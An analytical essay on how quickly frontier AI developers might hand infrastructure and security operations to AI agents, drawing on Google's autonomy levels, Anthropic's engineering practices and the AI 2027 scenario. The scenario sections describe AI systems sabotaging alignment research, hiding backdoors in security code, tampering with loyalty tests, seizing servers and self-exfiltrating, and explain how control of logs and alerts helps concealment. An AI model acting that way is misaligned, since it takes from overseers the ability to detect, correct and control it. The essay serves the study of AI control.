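# How fast frontier AI developers would hand infrastructure and security operations to AI

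## What infrastructure and security operations are, and what it means to hand them over

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Infrastructure operations is the work of running the very large computing installations they depend on. This includes the clusters of machines, the networks between them, the software that assigns work to machines, and the systems that build and release new code and answer users' requests with a model. Security operations covers granting and revoking access to all of this, watching for intruders, investigating alerts, responding to attacks, and protecting the model weights, which are the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model.

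Ordinary software has automated parts of infrastructure and security operations for decades. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, can take on parts that used to need an engineer's judgment, such as working out why a service has failed. In a handover, people pass such a task to AI. The pace of handovers matters because many scenarios in which AI systems take over the company that built them start with a company that already lets AI run its clusters and security.

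### The layers and who runs them

The bottom layer of infrastructure consists of buildings, power, chips and network cables, and most developers rent much of it. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at a site in Abilene, Texas, that runs on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* lists Microsoft, Amazon's AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as further suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI now prefers leasing capacity to owning it. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Google DeepMind, however, belongs to a company that does not rely on outside clouds,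 according to Buck Shlegeris's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, a Redwood Research essay on the security risks of AI agents inside AI companies.

Two outages in July 2026 show how responsibility for infrastructure is divided between AI developers and the cloud providers they rent from. OpenAI (2026) reported that on July 19, cloud maintenance cut the capacity of an internal service in one region, and OpenAI's engineers responded by sending traffic elsewhere. Four days later, a provider's network maintenance went wrong and disrupted traffic into and out of a region. The provider's automated defenses against traffic floods then caused a second wave of problems (OpenAI, 2026).

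The next layer above the hardware is the software that allocates it. A job scheduler assigns training runs and experiments to machines. A hypervisor splits one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps them separate. On rented machines, the hypervisor usually belongs to the cloud provider, while the developer more often runs its own scheduling. OpenAI operates hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used system that places programs on machines and restarts the programs when they fail. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) distinguishes the control plane of such a cluster, which administers it, from the data plane, which answers requests.

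The developer's own engineers run build and deployment, the pipeline that turns changed code into a running service. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported in 2024 that OpenAI restricted access to this pipeline and required several people to approve infrastructure changes. Model serving then routes each request to a server with the right model. Anthropic releases changes to model serving to small "canary" groups first, so that a fault reaches few users before somebody notices.

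Identity and access systems control which people and programs may do what. According to Maginative, OpenAI's research clusters used Microsoft's Entra ID to verify users' identities and an in-house tool, AccessManager, to grant temporary permissions. Many other systems depend on this layer. OpenAI (2026) reported that on July 25, 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted a service used for authentication, and users saw errors in ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. The last layer is detection and response, where security staff collect logs, investigate alerts and contain attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* adds threat intelligence and insider-risk programs to that list.

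A developer can hand over only the operations it runs itself. If Amazon owns the hypervisor, Amazon decides whether an AI agent maintains it, and a fast handover at the developer would not affect that layer.

### Using a cluster and administering it

AI agents can do a lot of work on a cluster without being handed its infrastructure or security operations. Shlegeris imagines hundreds of thousands of AI agents doing research inside an AI company and asks what permissions they would need. In the more hopeful case, they have roughly the permissions of a human researcher at Google DeepMind. They submit jobs to the scheduler, and the infrastructure stops those jobs from accessing anything outside their permissions. In the more worrying case, the agents write the infrastructure itself, including the job scheduler, the operating-system kernel, the router software and the drivers that connect the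 chips, so they maintain the code that is supposed to confine them.

Shlegeris wrote about code, but the same distinction applies between using a cluster and administering it. An agent that restarts the control plane or adds a colleague to an access group is administering the cluster, even if it writes none of the scheduler's code. An agent that designs a better training algorithm and queues two thousand experiments is still a user. So we cannot infer how much of a company's operations AI runs from how much of its code or research AI produces.

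Shlegeris says explicitly that an agent can still be unsafe if it remains a user. An agent with a researcher's ordinary permissions might start unauthorized copies of a model whose weights it can already access, or plant flaws in the data for the next model. Giving an agent infrastructure work adds another source of danger.

Administrators, unlike ordinary users, have privileged access, which is permission to read or change systems that others depend on. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on security, uses the term "infrastructure access" for the ability to bypass normal access controls. Its examples include logging in directly to a machine, changing encryption requirements and reducing how much a system logs. In the chapter's sample classification, this access is high risk even when the data is open to everyone in the company. Someone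 who can reduce logging can also make their own actions harder to trace.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* applies this rule to outside firms, which may use "root" or "administrator" accounts only when the task technically requires them and under an approved procedure. Multi-party authorization requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action before it runs. It catches mistakes as well as malice, but Barrett and colleagues warn that it has little value where an engineer does not feel free to refuse a manager's request. They also describe "breakglass" access, an emergency route that bypasses the authorization system.

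"Blast radius" is engineers' term for the most damage that one mistaken or hostile action could do with the permissions it has. A mistake alone can have a large blast radius. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI engineers accidentally disrupted all of the company's services for more than four hours. They had released a new monitoring service that passed its test on a smaller cluster but flooded the control planes of the large clusters with requests.

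### Google's autonomy levels

Google has published a usable scale for measuring a handover. It comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large production systems running, which includes being on call when they fail. Malesevic and Heiser explain in *AI in SRE* that Google has long managed production with autonomous systems, but AI-based ones are more powerful and not always deterministic, so the company began to track how autonomous each system is. The longer white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, *AI in SRE*, defines five levels of autonomy by who performs each part of handling an incident.

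| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Act | Self-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

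"Self-direct" means carrying an incident through several steps and changing the plan as results come in. The white paper is slightly inconsistent about L0. Its table shows monitoring as automated, as here, but its text describes every activity at that level as human-driven. The table fits ordinary practice better, because conventional alarms have monitored servers since long before language models existed. The white paper also heads the approval column "Mitigate", though its definitions of the levels refer to approval.

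Papapanagiotou and colleagues set a different condition for reaching each level. L1 needs little more than tools that people adopt. L2 needs confidence that the system proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out. They call the move from L2 to L3 critical and ask for much stronger proof of reliability, because the system then changes production without anyone approving in real time. L4 depends on whether the system can handle situations that no single predefined action resolves.

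### One faulty release at each level

On January 14, 2026, a release at Anthropic reduced the capacity for serving two Claude models, and users began to get errors. Anthropic rolled the release back, and service returned to normal within about four hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026). Suppose a developer ships a similar release with its operations at each of Google's levels in turn.

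At L0, an alarm pages the on-call engineer when the error rate crosses a threshold. The engineer reads the logs, sees that the errors began just after a release, decides to restore the previous version, types the command and watches the error rate fall.

At L1, the engineer opens the alert and finds a diagnosis from an AI agent. The agent has compared the time the errors started with the list of recent changes, identified the likely cause and suggested a rollback. The engineer checks the reasoning, decides what to do and still types the command.

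At L2, the agent prepares the rollback and runs it once the engineer approves. The engineer's only remaining job is to approve or reject it, which protects the system only to the extent that the engineer examines the evidence first.

At L3, the developer has decided in advance that an agent may roll back a recent release without asking, within set limits. The agent detects the errors, chooses the rollback and carries it out, and the engineer may learn of it from a notification. People still exercise control, but by setting the limits instead of approving each rollback. If the rollback doesn't fix the problem, the engineer takes over.

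At L4 the agent keeps working if its first fix fails. It tries another, undoes any change that made things worse, and stays with the incident until the system is stable. In the real January incident, Anthropic announced at 09:34 UTC that a fix was rolling out, was working on a fix again by 10:16, and declared the incident resolved at 14:17. An L3 agent might have managed the first attempt, but handling the hours that followed would take an L4 agent.

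Sometimes, though, repair takes longer than diagnosis. In the December 2024 outage, OpenAI identified the root cause at 3:16 p.m., three minutes after the first alerts, but no cluster recovered until 4:36. Engineers needed the control plane to remove the faulty service, but the overload had locked them out of it. They simultaneously shrank clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces and added server capacity until they regained enough control to remove the service. An agent could have handled that incident at L4 only with permission to take all of these steps on clusters across the company. Its blast radius would have been far larger than that of an agent that can only reverse one release.

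The same scale applies to security work with little change. An agent can watch the logs, investigate a suspicious login, propose cutting off the account, cut it off, and pursue the intruder through other systems. The consequences of a wrong approval differ, because a bad rollback usually shows up in the error rate, while a wrongly dismissed alert may go unnoticed.

### Why "how fast" has several answers

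A hypothetical developer has 100 incidents a month. AI agents investigate all 100 and carry out the fix for 60, including 20 minor ones that they fix without asking anyone. No agent can change its own permissions or anyone else's. Observers could truthfully report that AI does all of the investigating, that it carries out a third of its fixes without approval, or that people have kept full control over access. A forecast that AI will "run operations" by some date could mean any of these.

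AI can do more of the work while people keep control of approvals. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes how the company built GPT-4 into AccessManager to suggest which narrow role would give an employee the access they wanted. People remained in the loop on the request, and multi-party approval was also needed when the policy for that role required it. The model did part of an administrator's security work but had no power to grant access.

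A developer can give AI more work while tightening permissions. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The company wrote that it expected models "to soon drive most security work", but also that it had reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time, whether or not a task needs them) and isolated risky workloads more strictly from the internet.

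Google's scale has a column for approving an action but none for deciding what an agent may do. An L4 agent might handle every incident from start to finish within limits it cannot change, but an agent that can edit access rules could promote itself from L2 to L3 without anyone judging it reliable. Permissions can also change faster than agents take over investigation, which happens gradually as engineers connect them to logs and test their diagnoses. An administrator can grant or withdraw a permission in minutes, and Google's engineers keep an emergency control that revokes L3 permissions everywhere at once.

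## What takeover scenarios assume about the pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, month by month. In the story, AI runs OpenBrain's security by September 2027, six months after AI overtakes the company's best programmers. The scenario draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a prediction, though only as one of many possible futures. Other takeover scenarios depend much less on developers handing operations to AI, and parts of *AI 2027* would work without that step.

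### OpenBrain's handover, month by month

AI first appears in OpenBrain's security operations as a monitor. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the company's newest model, with the help of an insider who has administrator credentials. The thieves copy about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. Agent-1, an older model that monitors network traffic, detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. Agent-1's role is L1 at most on Google's scale, because people decide how to respond.

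In March a new model, Agent-3, becomes a "superhuman coder", meaning it can do any coding task that OpenBrain's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, and by June they write and test code and add it to a shared codebase autonomously. The scenario doesn't specify who releases that code into the systems that run the clusters, so Agent-3 could be doing all of this as an ordinary user.

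Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. That month it already has "significant control over OpenBrain's day-to-day operation" and handles the company's cybersecurity. "Day-to-day operation" could mean the clusters, the business or both. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the security work more clearly in their notes to the scenario. Copies of Agent-4 watch the network for threats and constantly try to break into OpenBrain's own systems, and other copies patch the weaknesses they find. Agent-3 reads every line of code and reports suspicious activity to people, but Kokotajlo and Lifland don't mention anyone who approves each patch, so the security work fits L3.

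The authors do not use Google's levels, so the placements in this table are interpretations.

| Date in the story | What AI does | Likely level | Months after superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Watches network traffic and alerts people | L1 at most | −1 |
| June 2027 | Writes, tests and pushes code | Unclear | 3 |
| September 2027 | Watches the network, finds weaknesses and patches them | L3 | 6 |
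| Mid-2028 (one of two endings) | Controls all of the company's computing | L4 | About 15 |

### Why OpenBrain lets AI run its security

AI 2027 gives only a brief reason: Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker, and the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme. Other events in the story help explain the choice. The February theft succeeded because of a human insider. In May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or fires some of the people who can't get one. Losing them hurts the company only somewhat, because AI already does so much of the work.

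In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to the company's most valuable secrets in December 2026, with 20 of them leaking to China. By August 2027, he expects 200 employees with access and one leaker. OpenBrain can reduce the group to 200 because AI does most of the research. Dean also expects the company to reach the highest level of protection for its secrets in 2028, mostly through "superhuman AI surveillance and security decision making".

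A company that fears spies and has a superhuman hacker would plausibly want the hacker to run its defenses, but AI 2027 doesn't describe how the company would come to approve this. OpenBrain lets Agent-4 work at L3 within weeks of the model's arrival, and the scenario mentions no proof of reliability of the kind Google requires for that step. Agent-4 gets no trial period in security, although AI 2027 does describe trust growing slowly in another area, where Agent-3 advises on company strategy and wins over skeptical managers over several months as it builds a track record.

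Dean also does not forecast when AI will get which permissions. He estimates hacking skill, theft and the odds of AI seizing its own servers at intervals of a few months. The September handover therefore rests on the authors' judgment about how a frightened company in a race would behave. They offer no evidence of how companies have handed over such work before.

OpenBrain's oversight of Agent-4 is also weaker than the large number of Agent-3 monitors suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that monitoring gets 1 percent of the company's computing power. If the monitoring model uses a tenth as much computing power per step as Agent-4, it can check a tenth of the steps in Agent-4's computation. Agent-4 is also much smarter than the models that check it.

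### The two endings

By October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against the company. When random noise disturbs Agent-4, it does better on some alignment tasks (research into giving AI the goals its developers intend), as though it had been putting effort into sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using it.

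In the "race" ending they vote 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain still uses older models to monitor everything, but Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has complete control of the company's computing. People still have to approve high-level decisions, and they almost always do. Their approval no longer protects them because they rely on information that comes through systems Agent-5 has subverted.

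The "slowdown" ending starts with the opposite vote, also 6–4. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and questions isolated copies about their earlier research. The copies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models to continue the work. A company that had handed over its security at L3 thus takes it back within weeks, partly because Agent-4 has not used its position to resist. AI 2027 says little about how OpenBrain defends its network in the meantime, although running without the system that had been patching everything would probably be the hardest part for a real security team.

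China never reverses its own handover in the slowdown ending. In June 2028 American diplomats claim that China's leading model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be loyal, and offer tests that China can run in its own data centers. The tests find no sign of disloyalty. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 has tampered with the tests and ask how long it has effectively been in charge of security at those data centers. They make no progress because China no longer has a computer it can trust to check the answer.

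### How much the plots depend on the handover

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 mainly tries to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to itself, which requires a research job rather than administrator rights. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that Agent-4 can do most of this work openly, because it looks much like the alignment research that OpenBrain has asked for. OpenBrain could have people run every cluster and answer every alert and still train a disloyal successor. Agent-4's control over security also doesn't protect it from suspicion, because the evidence against it comes from safety experiments.

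Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data center. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the risk of detection would outweigh the benefits, since an AI that appears loyal will get more responsibility anyway. They admit they could be wrong. An AI might try to escape, for instance, if it found it hard to build a successor loyal to itself, or if it expected only mild consequences for getting caught.

Seizing servers seems to depend more on the handover, since administrators already control the servers. Dean distinguishes two degrees of seizure. In partial subversion, an AI controls enough machines to run work that nobody monitors, and people can't regain control without shutting the machines down. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In full subversion, the AI controls a whole cluster, including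 the means of switching it off, so people would have to physically alter the hardware to regain control. Dean also considers self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where it is supposed to stay. He gives these odds that OpenBrain's best model would succeed.

| Outcome | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
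| Full subversion | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The poll behind these odds does not assume that AI runs operations. In January 2025, at a forecasting session on AI security, Dean asked about ten people how good at hacking an AI would have to be to take root control, the highest level of permission, of its own server. The AI in the question runs automated research in a data center built to withstand ordinary attacks by state hackers. Dean measures skill by the "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, counted in the hours a top team of five would need. The group's answer was roughly a year of work, or 3,000 hours. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's AI reaches that level around October 2027.

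By these numbers, the handover saves Agent-4 about a month. OpenBrain puts it in charge of security by September, and it could probably have broken in by October while working as a researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that Agent-4 could "more than likely" find a way to get root access on some of its servers. A slow handover of operations would therefore protect OpenBrain much less than it seems to.

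The estimate is uncertain, though, because about ten people answered an unusual question and the one-month gap depends on how fast hacking skill grows. Dean has the hacking horizon rise from 400 hours in August 2027 to 200,000 hours in December, a 500-fold increase in four months, because AI is greatly speeding up AI research. If the horizon instead doubled every four months, the rate *AI 2027* cites for coding tasks since 2024, going from 400 to 3,000 hours would take almost a year, and withholding administrator rights would protect the company throughout.

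Running security also helps an AI in ways that breaking in does not. A break-in can leave traces that someone else may be watching for. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that even Agent-5 could show people faked code but at first refrains, because the risk of detection is too high. An AI that investigates the alerts runs less risk of detection, since it would be investigating itself. Dean writes that an AI could also get in without a break-in, by hiding backdoors in security code that people ask it to write. Once it is far better than people at security, it may be writing most of that code. This is one reason he still gives AI a real chance of escaping from the most secure data centers.

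So the handover matters most for concealment. An AI can corrupt its successor while working as a researcher, and one that is good enough at hacking can take servers without permission. Keeping either secret for months is much easier for an AI that administers the logs, alerts and tests. Handing over the job scheduler but keeping people, or a separate system they trust, in charge of detection would have blocked much of the race ending, though it would not have stopped Agent-4 from sabotaging research.

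### Takeovers led by people

In some scenarios, a person leads the takeover. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) imagines a chief executive who secretly makes the company's models loyal to himself. Kastner developed the story with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its members estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over first. Kastner considers his story one of a few that are about equally likely.

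This plot depends little on how many months pass between superhuman coding and AI control of security. The chief executive already has authority over the company and needs a way around the employees who might notice or object. The plot could work even with AI at L1 or L2 in operations, if he could change how the company trains its models without anybody checking. One reader of Kastner's story asked whether the plot would still work against good insider security that covered the chief executive too. That is the right test, because multi-party authorization is weak against a boss.

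*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyzes the same danger more generally, without a timeline of events. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. Leaders could then build an AI workforce loyal only to them, give AI secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. Forethought's summary of the same work, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that a chief executive could also order the existing AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal.

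The handover matters to their argument because every engineer who still runs a cluster or investigates alerts is someone a would-be dictator has to persuade, deceive or get around. If AI agents do those jobs and obey the chief executive, he has fewer people to worry about, an effect that Google's scale doesn't capture. A slow handover would help even if the AI had no bad intentions of its own, provided that the remaining engineers can see what happens in training and are free to object. The argument doesn't imply any particular level of autonomy.

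### How the timetable has held up

*AI 2027* says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. If the handover sped up or slowed down by the same factor, the six months between superhuman coding and AI control of security could shrink to about five weeks or stretch to two and a half years. A July 2025 update to the forecast made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, but kept 2027 as a serious possibility.

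They have since compared their scenario with events and estimated that real progress has run at roughly 65 to 90 percent of its pace, depending on the update. If the whole timetable from April 2025 stretched by the same proportion, AI would be running OpenBrain's security between December 2027 and about the end of 2028. The gap between superhuman coding and that point would grow from six months to between seven and nine.

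But the predictions for 2025 and 2026 that anyone can easily check concern things like benchmark scores, revenue and data center spending, so the gradings do not measure the handover of operations. A developer could match all of these predictions while its engineers still approved every change to its clusters, or fall behind on them after giving agents broad permissions. The story's earliest event involving AI in security operations is Agent-1's alert about the theft, dated February 2027.

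## The case for a fast handover

People who expect real developers to hand over operations quickly mostly have more mundane reasons than the fear of spies that drives OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. AI writes code faster than people can check and release it, and infrastructure designed for human engineers may suit agents badly. Few engineers understand these systems, and delay gives rivals and attackers an advantage. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's accounts of its own engineering, and Anthropic sells the tools it describes.

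### More code than people can check

The argument from volume starts with the premise that AI multiplies the code each engineer produces. Someone or something still has to review each change, release it and repair whatever it breaks, and people can't do these jobs many times faster than before. So a developer must either give AI much of this work or lose most of the speed that AI coding offers.

The typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says this figure, which counts lines of code, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much output with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Google's engineers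 also plan for a fourfold increase in the pace of development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that line-by-line review does not scale to 4 or 10 times as much code, because tired reviewers start approving changes without really reading them.

Suppose an engineer spends two hours a day reviewing colleagues' code. If those colleagues start producing four times as much and reviewing gets no faster, reviewing it will take eight hours a day, and if they produce eight times as much, it will take sixteen.

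Anthropic (2026) reports even faster growth, from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 2,500 changes takes about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or 625 people. If total review time stayed at 417 hours a day, each of the 30,000 changes would get about 50 seconds.

The twelvefold rise may exaggerate the extra work, though. Anthropic's chart of daily merges, annotated by Willison (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows a new review tool almost completely replacing the old one between late May and mid-July. If the new tool encourages smaller changes, part of the rise comes from splitting the same work into more merges. Merges also fell below 1,000 a day during a "quiet week" in late July, so people probably still start much of the work. Anthropic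 is also far from typical. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that its customers pushed 50 percent more code changes over the past year.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that once most of the company's developers were running several agents, the team could move only as fast as people could review code. Several specialized agents now review each change, and Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code. The company logs every automated approval, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes. New AI reviewers begin in "shadow mode", in which a person must approve their comments, until the company trusts them.

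More releases can mean more failures as well as more review. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer writes that "the only way to keep up with agentic coding is agentic CI" (continuous integration, the system that automatically builds and tests each change). Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further and argue that Google needs agents that change production themselves to hold the cost of operations steady while development speeds up fourfold.

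If the share of changes that cause incidents stays the same, four times as many changes will cause four times as many incidents. AI would then have to resolve three out of four incidents without human help to keep the human workload constant. With eight times as many changes, it would have to resolve seven out of eight.

Repairs also get harder, because when dozens of changes have followed a faulty one, restoring the last good version might remove a later security fix. Google's engineers therefore want AI to write and release a targeted patch, which takes more judgment than the rollback an L3 agent could perform.

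The calculation about incidents assumes a fixed failure rate, but better testing can lower that rate. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell 35 percent, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. But Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If it caught the same share of bugs in new code, a developer making four times as many changes would still have about 2.7 times as many incidents.

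Other cases suggest that people can keep the final say over code changes at quite high volumes. In August 2026, Anthropic engineers merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to make claude.ai faster, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). Claude found the bottlenecks, wrote the fixes and monitored each release, but people approved every change. The team says none of the changes caused a rollback or an incident that customers noticed. It put risky changes behind feature flags, which turn new code on or off without another release, and tried the riskiest on employees first. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a smaller software company that roughly doubled its merges on peak weekdays and says it did not lower its standards.

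High volumes of code changes also predate AI agents. In early 2015, Google's codebase received about 40,000 changes on a typical working day, 24,000 of them from conventional automated systems.

Ordinary automation can also prevent some human mistakes. Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, after somebody got a manual release step wrong. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) quotes the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, saying the company had improved its release automation. A script that runs every step would be enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

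Even Anthropic's "agentic CI" leaves most of the authority with people. Claude investigates failures and most often proposes a fix, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. So volume is a strong reason to quickly hand over review and investigation, but a weaker reason to let agents change production on their own. This objection is less convincing if people approve changes without careful review. The claude.ai team approved about 300 changes per working day. A team that approved everything within seconds would formally be at L2 on Google's scale but operate at L3 in practice.

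### Infrastructure built for people

Besides the volume of code that runs on a developer's infrastructure, Shlegeris considers whether developers would want AI to rewrite the infrastructure itself. He starts from *AI 2027*'s scenario for March 2027, in which 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder think at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 6 million human coders. By his admittedly sloppy numbers, the company would have about 10,000 times as many coders as in June 2025 but only 7 times as much computing power, so each coder would have roughly a thousandth as much. It would then make sense to use a lot of labor to save a little computing time.

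Researchers at today's companies often waste computing power to save themselves trouble, for instance by repeatedly rebuilding containers, which are packages that keep one program's software separate from another's. Agents could put up with more trouble, perhaps working side by side on one server, even under the same user account, and coordinating to avoid collisions. The company would get more out of its machines but find it much harder to track which agent passed information to which. Agents that share a processor or memory can also leak information through side channels, such as small changes in how fast the machine responds. Preventing these leaks usually means leaving some of the machine idle.

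New hardware is another reason to expect rewrites. Network equipment for AI is changing quickly, and some routers now let customers program them to do part of the calculation in a training run. A flaw in the customer's code could expose traffic across the cluster. If existing infrastructure code is inefficient, a company would also want AI to speed it up.

A developer might decide to replace all its off-the-shelf software with newly written code because it fears that attackers already know of flaws in that software or have planted some. It might also rebuild a data center in a hurry to protect it physically, perhaps under requirements that rule out its usual cloud provider.

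Shlegeris is unsure how much any of this matters. He guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that isn't critical to security, such as new model architectures. Cheap AI labor could also improve security, because agents can tolerate detailed permission rules that human researchers would find maddening. Most of the infrastructure engineers he spoke to had not thought this far ahead.

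Anthropic has since provided a real example by replacing git, the industry-standard source control system, which stores a company's code and records every change to it. Git gives each user a complete copy of the code and its history so that people can work offline. By 2026 the history of Anthropic's main codebase took up almost 100 GB, and its automated tests fetched the code about 25 million times a day. Nearly all of the system's users were agents and automated jobs that were always online. Anthropic built a replacement called Scion, which fetches only the data a job needs, and moved the whole codebase to it in five months.

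The result fits Shlegeris's reasoning about efficiency and different ways of working. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* reports that Scion needs a two-hundredth of the processors and memory that the company's internal copies of git required. Fetching code takes seconds instead of minutes, and automated testing uses 25 percent less processor capacity. A team of seven built Scion, a code review tool and about half a dozen related systems. Second Thoughts compares this with a similar project at Google that took a larger team more than four years, though it says Google's task was harder.

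Claude did most of the coding for Scion. Engineers decided how the systems would fit together, what trade-offs to make and how fast Scion had to be, while Claude wrote the implementation, according to Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026). Engineers had written most of the software for importing code from git by hand, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then rewrote it. The new version ran four times as fast and used a twentieth of the memory, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*.

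All the engineers now rate Claude as better than themselves at writing code, but they often had to tell it "no". Claude sometimes broke a basic rule of the design to accommodate a pattern the system should never have allowed, or built defenses against hypothetical problems. At other times it wrote a brute-force solution where a suitable tool already existed. People still review every change to Scion, but they look at what the change is for and no longer read every line.

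Source control is critical to security because whoever controls it can affect what code the company runs. Scion also enforces access rules for individual directories of code, so Claude wrote part of the system that limits what its users, including other copies of Claude, may change. But those detailed rules are the opposite of the loosened isolation that Shlegeris feared. The team also kept established services underneath Scion, including Google's Spanner database, so a bug in Scion probably wouldn't destroy the code.

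However, Claude could write all of Scion without standing permission to administer it, so the argument proves less about operations. Engineers can test such a system in simulation before trusting it with real work, as Anthropic did, whereas an agent that administers a live cluster acts on it directly. Testing first is a much better safeguard against an AI's mistakes than against deliberate sabotage. An untrusted agent, one whose good intentions its operator can't vouch for, could hide a backdoor in the details of a change, where a reviewer who checks the change's purpose could easily miss it.

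Few other companies could copy the project because, according to Mynavi News, Anthropic says it spends far more on AI usage for internal development than other firms could realistically afford. But Anthropic also expects many companies to reach git's limits within 6 to 12 months, and other frontier developers seem most likely to respond by building their own systems.

### Too few people who know the systems

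A developer might also hand over operations because it can't find enough people to run them. The work grows with the number of machines and changes, while it takes years to train an engineer who understands how a large system fails. Engineers who have that knowledge spend much of their time on interruptions, so an agent that can take the night shift is very attractive.

Evidence of a shortage at AI developers is mostly anecdotal. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a manager recalls that the Claude Code team, when they joined it, lacked the systems engineering experts it needed to build a web version of the product. The manager now gives less weight to how much code a candidate can produce, because the models handle that, and looks for expertise that the team still needs from people. A shortage in the wider labor market wouldn't prove that frontier developers have one too,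 since they can presumably outbid most other employers.

There is better evidence that AI saves scarce staff a lot of time. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Another time, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days.

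Security teams have seen similar savings. Anthropic used to have specialists assess the security of each project before anyone built it. Claude now reads the design and looks for weaknesses, which Clinton says saved the application security team most of its time. Once the team had confidence in these assessments, it let project teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough. This gave Claude a modest amount of authority, which Anthropic handed over largely because Claude had worked well as an adviser.

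To remove a flaw found throughout a company's code, a security chief traditionally had to persuade every department to lend engineers for several quarters. Clinton writes that Claude can change tens of thousands of lines in days. This saves both labor and negotiation, and a company short of specialists may value avoiding the negotiation more.

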